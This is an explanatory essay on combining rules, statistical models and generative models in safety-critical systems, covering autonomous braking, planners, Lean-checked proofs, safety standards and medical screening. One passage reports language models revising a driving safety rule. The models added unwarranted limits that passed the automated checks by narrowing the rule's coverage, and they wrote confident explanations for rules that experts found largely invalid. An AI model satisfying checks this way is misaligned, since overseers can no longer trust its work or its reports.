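Rule-based, statistical and generative systems fail in different ways, so engineers often combine them, hoping that one part will catch another's mistakes. Researchers call a system neuro-symbolic if it combines a neural network with written rules or formal logic.

*Neurosymbolic AI for Safe and Trustworthy High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a technical note without peer review, argues for combining neural networks with rules in medicine, welfare and driving. Networks are good at recognising patterns and rules are good at reasoning, so the network should interpret the data and the rules should block any decision that breaks a guideline or a law. The rules also leave a record of which guideline applied. In one example, a rule stops a trained model from recommending antibiotics for a viral infection.

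The rule against prescribing antibiotics for viral infections is medically sound, but it relies on the neural network's diagnosis. If the network mistakes a bacterial infection for a viral one, the rule blocks the antibiotic the patient needs. A combination can therefore still fail where one part relies on another's result.

### Learned perception feeding written rules

Automatic emergency braking, now common in ordinary cars, usually combines learned perception with written rules. A trained network finds vehicles and people in the camera image, and sensors measure their distance and closing speed. Written code uses these measurements to calculate the time to collision, much as TCAS II does for aircraft. If that time falls below a limit and the driver has not reacted, the car brakes. The network recognises pedestrians, a task nobody could write good rules for, and the written code sets a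 braking limit that engineers can read and change.

The same arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than 100 metres away. The perception software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times. Four written assumptions made these errors much more dangerous:

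- The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road.
- The software treated an unknown object as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- After detecting an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, in case of a false alarm.

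The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. Immediate hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, could have cut the speed at impact to about 15 miles per hour. The one-second delay used up most of the remaining time, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The board found that the probable cause was that the safety driver had been looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

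The technical note uses the Tempe crash to argue for a symbolic layer that would, for example, slow the car when it cannot identify an object. But the car already had written rules, and under them it ignored an unidentified object beside its path. Better rules would have helped. Uber later removed the delay and changed the other assumptions, and in a simulation of the same encounter the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Volvo, which made the car, simulated the encounter with its factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

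Whoever writes such rules has to know how the perception software fails. A car that brakes hard for every unidentified object will also brake for plastic bags, and the driver behind may not react in time. Uber had added the delay to deal with false alarms like these.

### A language model that translates for a solver

A conventional planner returns only valid plans, but an expert usually has to describe the problem in a formal language first. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system in which a language model does this. The model reads a request in ordinary English, lists the objects, goals and constraints, and rewrites them in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and a separate program reports errors in the description. The model corrects the description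 in up to four rounds, then translates the plan back into English.

The table gives the share of problems solved with and without the planner. The first four tasks need long sequences of actions, and the last three are mostly about fitting appointments or visits together.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
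| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores on the first four tasks but didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which could already solve them. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are suspiciously low. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same tasks without help, so the settings may have held GPT-5.4 back.

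Trip planning illustrates how translation can fail. Suppose someone wants three days in Rome and three in Paris. If the travel day counts for both cities, the trip takes five days, but if it counts only for Rome, the trip takes six. The test used the first reading, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 used the second. A planner given the second reading will correctly find that no five-day trip exists, but its search cannot reveal that the user meant something else. La Malfa and colleagues fairly blame the test's ambiguity, but people's requests are often ambiguous too.

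Translating a problem into a formal description can also worsen a good model's results. On hard versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of the problems by itself and 20% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. When a model can already solve a problem, writing the description adds a step where it can make a mistake.

The small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-5-mini graded the answers and its grading was inconsistent. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the score on one task varied by 12 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gains of 50 points or more.

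### What a checker is worth

Another way to combine systems is to let a generative model propose an answer and have a checker accept or reject it before anyone uses it. If a share *p* of the proposals is right, and the checker passes every right one and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 90% of the generator's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 900 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. But if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, as a second language model often does, it might accept half of the wrong answers. That would be 50 wrong answers, or 5.3% of those accepted.

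| Share of proposals that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the checker passes 5% of wrong ones | Accepted answers that are wrong, if it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% |

Passing the same checker is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct on hard problems, where most proposals are wrong. Letting the generator try again after each rejection can make this worse. If the generator cannot solve a problem at all, and each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, then 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing an accepted wrong answer.

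A checker that never passes a wrong answer avoids both difficulties, but it can test an answer only against the version of the problem it is given. If a model mistranslates 3% of the problems and the system solves those as often as the others, 3% of the answers that pass will be answers to the wrong problem.

### Safety rules that passed every automatic check

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to revise a safety rule. The rule stated the conditions in which an automated car would stay in its lane, but it did not match the results of 27 of 198 simulated drives.

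For each disagreement, the researchers estimated the real limit by looking for the smallest change in conditions that would reverse the outcome. They gave this evidence and a grammar for writing rules to eight versions of language models. The system checked each proposed rule against the simulated drives and the existing rules, and sent failures back to the model. All eight models eventually produced a rule with no disagreements.

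Experts then found faults that the checks had missed. Some models had added limits with no basis in the car's stated operating conditions, for example by changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". A tighter limit like this may leave safe conditions unapproved, even though it looks cautious. It can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. Under the paper's definition, a rule can conflict only with drives it applies to, so a narrower rule can have fewer conflicts simply because it covers fewer drives.

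The explanations were a poor guide to the quality of the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation got full marks for clarity, but the experts judged about four-fifths of the conditions in its rule invalid. The study is preliminary. It covered one driving subsystem, and the researchers tested the revised rules on the same 198 drives they had used to revise them.

### Mathematical proofs checked in Lean

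Mathematics has much stronger checkers. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean has no bugs and the author has added no extra assumptions, any proof it accepts is valid.

OpenAI combined Lean with a generative model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes how this was done for an earlier set of ten open problems. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then rewrote the proofs in Lean.

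On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many of the proofs" came with Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain problems.

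The warning was justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that two others depended on it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that includes only problems found within days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts that Lean has not checked, which are the majority.

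The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results for only about one in ten. If it had proposed a proof for every problem, and a human referee passed 5% of the wrong ones, almost a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. That share would be smaller if the model gave up on many of the problems, as it may well have done. But even good judges can be misled by a plausible proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found an error in an attempt the company had been confident about.

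### The proof that Lean checked and the one people read

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without confirming that the accompanying paper proves it correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and an incorrect proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², a product that equals −1 when *x* is 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they told the model to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone told only that Lean had accepted the result could easily think that the original proof was right.

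They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. To control the size of one function, the paper uses bounds on four additional derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five. The Lean version therefore proves a weaker statement at that step, by a different method. Elsewhere, the two versions give different formulas for the effect of pressure.

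Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps still have to check the written proof themselves.

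Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all mathematical texts. People can still check a single translation carefully. For a famous problem, they mainly have to check the theorem's statement and definitions against the original, and these are usually much shorter than the proof.

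A similar mismatch could be dangerous in a hospital. Software might verify a formal rule for drug doses while nurses follow a printed protocol that differs from it. The check would be correct, but the patient could still get the wrong dose.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex design pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers understand well. The complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety after the complex controller's next command. If the simple controller couldn't, the monitor blocks the command and the simple controller takes over.

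The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. The airliner's normal controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for decades. The normal controller had to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one could handle.

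The monitor has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car's simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs *v*²/(2 × 6) metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second, or 33 metres at 20 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the controller has to take over when a stationary obstacle is about 35 metres away. Engineers would add a margin for delays in the brakes and for any acceleration between checks.

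The complex controller could be a neural network too large to verify, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the sensors. But the argument fails if its assumptions are wrong. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and would then need 100 metres to stop. If the monitor uses the same perception software as the complex controller, both may miss the same pedestrian. A simple override can also cause an accident when its sensor is wrong, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

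The design also needs a fallback that is reliably safer than continuing. A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. Giving antibiotics to a patient with a possible infection carries risks, and so does withholding them, so a hospital may have no simple fallback that is always safe.

### Will general learning make these combinations unnecessary?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first but later holds progress back. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually do much better, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. On this view, the hand-written part of a neuro-symbolic system is a temporary aid that better learning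 will replace.

Recent work in mathematics supports his view on finding answers. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, helped achieve a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That December, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) still described the success of models working in ordinary mathematical language as mostly limited to high-school problems. Seven months later, according to a post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) of Lean's user forum, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score without Lean or any other tools. Gemini 3 Flash's planning results also support him, since adding a conventional planner did not improve them.

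Sutton argues against building in human knowledge of how to solve a problem, which does not imply that planners and proof checkers will disappear. His general methods are search and learning, and a conventional planner works by search. The proof checker Lean applies the same logical rules to every proof and contains no advice on how to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI's practice suggests that a checker is still useful when a model can find answers without it. According to Mint, developing the Navier–Stokes solution took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Without the Lean version, mathematicians would have had much less reason to trust the proof, which many of them struggled to follow.

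The case for neuro-symbolic AI is also strongest in planning and mathematics, where people can state exactly what counts as a right answer. The technical note mainly recommends it for medicine, welfare and driving, where the written rules have to cover people and streets. Those rules have the same weakness as MYCIN's, because the people who write them have to foresee the exceptions. Emergency braking partly avoids this by using a rule about distance and speed, which needs few assumptions about why someone is in the road.

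A checker will still be useful as models improve, though it will have fewer errors to catch. If 99.9% of a model's proposals are right, a checker that passes 5% of the wrong ones cuts the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. The difference hardly matters for a draft email, but a hospital that gives a million drug doses a year would have about 50 wrong doses instead of 1,000.

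## Which kind suits which safety-critical job?

Engineers can rarely choose freely among rules, statistical models and generative models, because safety standards and regulators accept some of them more readily than others. Most of the standards now in force predate the spread of deep learning, and committees are still revising them.

### AI in the basic safety standard

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. Committees for railways, machinery and the process industry have based their own standards on it. The standard grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could require SIL 1, while the controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft would need SIL 4.

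The edition in force, from 2010, lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward (Braband and Schäbe, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The edition is neutral at SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021). Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they must justify doing so. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the reasons for the label. AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification and to keep the software simple, predictable and testable.

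The standard's description of AI, which Braband and Schäbe quote, covers programs that predict and correct faults using rules derived from the specification. That is closer to an expert system than to a neural network, which the committee did not have in mind. Braband and Schäbe think the real concern is a control system that reconfigures itself after a fault and becomes unpredictable. They consider a learned component that is a permanent part of the design to be a different case.

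Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component's errors like random hardware failures and giving it part of the failure rate allowed for the whole system. A SIL 4 system that runs continuously may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Suppose the component gets half of that allowance and makes ten decisions an hour, each of them dangerous if wrong. It may then be wrong at most once in 2 billion decisions. By the 3/*N* bound, showing through use alone that a system reaches SIL 4 would take 300 million hours without a failure, so they conclude that assessors have to examine the model itself.

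A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sorts AI software into three technology classes from the technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024). Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and engineers know of suitable ones. Nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III.

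The draft of Part 1, summarised in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to class I, and to class II when combined with the extra requirements of TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It does not extend to class III software. The draft of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, mentions all three classes, so the two parts may not yet agree.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, criticised the classes in 2022, before TR 5469 came out. The classes depend on whether safety standards can handle a technology, not on its own features, so an engineer cannot determine a neural network's class by examining the network. The extra requirements for class II are also partly unfinished. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026.

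### Aircraft, cars, factories and medicine

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Passing such tests would prove little about a neural network, because its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a few tests can exercise every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody can trace to a requirement. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* counts avionics among the fields that ban AI at high safety levels, but the practical obstacle is this lack of traceability.

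The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) is writing rules that fit learned components better. Its November 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described both the November 2025 document and the newest issue of its AI guidance as proposals.

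For cars, by contrast, the main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, permits AI only by not mentioning it (*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*). In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) found that ISO 26262 covers none of the five neural network weaknesses they checked, which include poor generalisation and robustness. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers several. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. Braband and Schäbe quote a warning from its 2019 draft that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

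So far, there is only advice for power stations, waterworks and factories. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The risks it covers include models that drift over time and ways around safety procedures. Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, assess whether there is a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in safety and security (American Hospital Association, 2025). The association recommends the guidance to hospitals for their heating, doors and life-safety systems.

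The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device mainly by evidence about its intended use, so it can authorise a neural network without establishing how the network reaches an answer. It has authorised more than a thousand devices with AI, mostly statistical models that analyse images. Since December 2024, its guidance has let manufacturers obtain advance approval for planned updates, such as retraining, if they describe how they will test the updates. Generative models fit this system less easily because their intended use can be very broad. In October 2023 the FDA said it had not authorised any device that used generative AI, and it has since consulted advisers on how to evaluate such devices.

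The EU's AI Act defines AI to include both machine learning and logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so a hospital could not escape the Act by replacing a statistical model with an expert system like MYCIN. The definition excludes simple programs that only carry out rules written by people. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

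### Why machine learning strains safety engineering

Safety engineers traditionally list everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. In its 2025 study, the National Academies committee examined how well this works when part of the system is a model specified only by its training data.

The committee notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, while safety engineers expect failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. This comparison mixes errors per picture with failures per hour, and most misread pictures are harmless. But if a system made one critical decision an hour from a single picture, an error rate of 5% would be 50 million times too high. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, so the rest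 of the system has to allow for wrong perceptions. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

Engineers also limit where and when a self-driving car may operate, for example to motorways in daylight and good weather. The car then needs a fog detector. If that detector is a trained model, it makes mistakes too, and the restriction fails when it misses fog.

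Unfamiliar objects are even harder to test for. Developers can leave some kinds of vehicle out of the training data and test whether the system notices that they are new. The result predicts performance on real roads only if the unfamiliar objects there resemble the ones the developers left out, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

The study's main proposal is to stop relying on averages. Suppose a perception system misreads 1% of scenes in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 2% of its scenes are foggy, its average error is 1.4%, which looks good. In a city where 30% of scenes are foggy, the average rises to 6.7%. Under the committee's approach, developers list the situations the system will meet, set a required accuracy for each according to the harm an error could do, and collect data until the system meets every requirement. A separate team gathers its own test data. This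 would deal with foreseeable rare cases such as fog, but someone has to write the list, which is the same problem people face when they write rules for an expert system.

The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It also blames a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who use different methods and rarely talk to each other. Its evidence comes mostly from perception in vehicles and robots, and much less of it applies to a system that writes letters.

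### Five questions to ask about a job

The evidence on how each kind fails suggests five questions for anyone choosing a system.

1. *Can people write down the correct behaviour?* If they can, rules or a formal checker can enforce it, and a proof is possible.
2. *Is there representative and stable data?* A statistical model needs past cases that resemble future ones, with a right answer that people agree on. The first Epic sepsis model suffered on both counts.
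3. *Can someone check each output in time?* An error that a person or program can catch before it takes effect matters much less. The check has to be quicker than doing the work again.
4. *Is a wrong answer worse than none?* If so, the system should stop or abstain when in doubt. This only helps if stopping is safe.
5. *Who can intervene?* A person needs the time, the knowledge and the authority to overrule the system.

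The table applies them to three jobs.

| | Railway interlocking | Screening for diabetic eye disease | Drafting clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour written down? | Almost completely | No, but experts can label photographs | Only in part |
| Representative, stable data? | Not needed | Yes, if the cameras and patients are similar | The consultation supplies the facts, but speech and visits vary |
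| Each output checked in time? | Yes, by the interlocking itself | Not without an eye specialist | Yes, if the doctor reads the draft |
| Wrong answer worse than none? | Yes, because trains can stop | Usually, but an unscreened patient may go blind | Yes, because the doctor can write the note herself |
| Who can intervene? | Almost nobody once trains are moving | Staff can refer the patient, and screening is repeated | The doctor, before signing |

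### Railway interlocking

An interlocking prevents signallers, or the software that sets routes for them, from sending two trains into each other. Suppose signal *S* controls entry to a route over points *P* (movable rails at a junction) and track section *T*, and route *R* crosses it. The rule is

green(*S*) ⇒ locked(*P*) ∧ empty(*T*) ∧ ¬set(*R*)

A railway signal may be green only if the points are locked in the right position, the track is empty and no crossing route is set. A large station has thousands of such conditions, but railway engineers can write them all down, because they built the track and decide which trains may use it. Railway signalling is about as close as a physical system gets to the closed world that suited MYCIN.

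A station with 1,000 yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many to test. Engineers can instead prove safety by induction. If the starting state is safe and no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, then every state the station can reach is safe. Software can check for such a step without listing the states one by one.

Railways have used proofs of this sort for decades. Before Paris opened a driverless metro line in 1998, developers proved that its safety-critical train control software met a formal specification. They later reported that testing had found no errors in the proved part.

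The proof does not cover the equipment. In 1988, an electrician left an old wire loose during rewiring at Clapham Junction in London. The wire touched a terminal and kept a signal from turning red behind a stationary train, and 35 people died. Engineers normally design the equipment so that a loss of current turns the signal red. Stopping trains this way carries its own risk, because staff then have to direct them by hand, without the interlocking's protection.

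A learned model that was right 99.99% of the time would be a poor replacement for rules that already work. Railways have better uses for learned models outside the interlocking. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, cites work that uses deep learning to predict faults in the machines that move the points. A missed fault causes a delay, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection. A learned program could also propose routes that reduce delays, since the interlocking would reject any unsafe route.

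The choice would change if the job included recognising obstacles on the track. Track circuits detect trains but not fallen trees or children. A driverless train on an open line would need learned perception to detect those. It would then have the same problems as driverless cars, with a much longer braking distance.

### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment can prevent most of the resulting blindness, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so doctors recommend regular screening. Specialists can recognise this damage in a photograph far better than they can describe it in rules.

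In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could make this screening decision without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. Abràmoff founded the company that made the device. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. An independent reading centre assessed the same patients using more detailed photographs and scans.

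The researchers had fixed the software beforehand and had set pass marks of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. When adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The uncertainty range for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the true value could be below the pass mark. The device produced a result for 96% of patients, and a practice can send the rest to a specialist.

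The device missed about one in eight patients with the disease. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so yearly screening gives most of these patients another chance to be diagnosed. If misses were independent, the device would miss only 1.6% of patients with the disease twice in a row. The real share is probably higher, because the same software may miss the same faint damage again.

Results with other screening systems show that accuracy depends heavily on the product and the place. A clinic can tell very little about a product's accuracy just from knowing that it uses deep learning to read retinal photographs. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from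 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy rejected 21% of 1,838 images from clinics in Thailand as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). The system failed safely, but some patients then faced a trip to a distant hospital.

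A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), followed more than 7,600 patients in Thailand. The system detected 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who reviewed the images detected 85%. Specificity was about 95% for both. This is better evidence than a test on stored images because nurses used the system while screening patients.

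A statistical model suits screening for retinopathy because the question is narrow, experts largely agree on the answer and a missed case is rarely an emergency. A new camera or a different group of patients would be a reason to test the model again before relying on it. A specialist would be better for someone with sudden loss of vision, who needs an answer the same day. A specialist may also notice glaucoma or a tumour, which a program built only for retinopathy will not report.

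### Drafting clinical notes

Ambient scribe software records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Rules could fill in a form, but neither they nor a statistical model with one defined output could turn a rambling conversation into a readable history. In the United States, companies generally sell these scribes as documentation tools, without FDA authorisation.

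*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a language model made errors when writing notes from transcripts of consultations. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in the notes and found invented or unsupported content in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, though most of these omissions were minor.

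If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one invention, and about 18% contain a serious one. If doctors catch four out of five of the serious ones, about one signed note in 28 still contains a serious invention. The figures may be better with a current product, because the study pooled 18 set-ups that included early experiments, and the researchers reduced serious errors by improving the instructions. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells a scribe.

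Researchers have also tested scribes in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe reduced the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while the difference with the other was too small to rule out chance. Doctors reported occasionally seeing clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. The modest time saving would disappear if checking the drafts properly took a few minutes longer.

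The human-written notes that scribes replace also contain errors. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed almost 23,000 American patients who had read their notes (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*). Of these patients, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those who did considered it serious. These figures cannot be compared directly with the error rates for scribes, because patients and doctors look for different things.

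The doctor heard the conversation, so she can check a generated note more easily than people can check the output in most other uses of generative models. She can spot an invented symptom minutes after the visit, while she remembers what was said. Her memory helps less with omissions, and it fades if she signs twenty notes at the end of the day. A hospital could strengthen the check by linking each sentence of the note to the part of the recording that supports it, but it would have to keep the recording for a while.

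A generative model would no longer suit the job if its output took effect without the doctor's approval. Some products can already draft prescriptions and orders from the conversation. Another doctor may question a wrong dose in a note before it affects the patient, but one in an order can reach the patient within the hour. For orders, a hospital should let the model fill in a form, have software check the drug, dose and allergies against written rules, and require the doctor to approve each entry.

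### Should people be able to read the model?

The five questions do not cover whether anyone understands how a model works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this should often decide which model to use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that people should not use a model they can't understand for a serious decision if one they can understand performs as well.

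Rudin argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations of a model. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. If it differs in some cases, it is wrong about those, and the user cannot tell which.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A program that searches for short rules found one about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can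 check whether the court has applied such a rule to the right age, but a typing error can go unnoticed when a secret formula scores a long questionnaire. Rudin describes a prisoner who was denied parole after such an error.

The asthma example supports her, since doctors found the dangerous pattern only because one of the models was readable. The evidence from sepsis prediction is less clear. Version 2 of Epic's model is more accurate than version 1 and much harder to read, but Epic changed more than the type of model, so the comparison does not show that a readable model had to be less accurate.

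Rudin's approach is harder to apply to retinal photographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Her group has built image classifiers that show similar parts of training images as the reason for an answer. A user can see which parts the network treats as similar, but may still not know why.

Others doubt that reading a model helps as much as Rudin assumes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were no better at following it when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were ordinary people with little at stake, so doctors might do better. They also used the model case by case, whereas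 experts found the asthma pattern by inspecting a model before anyone used it, and readability may help most at that stage.

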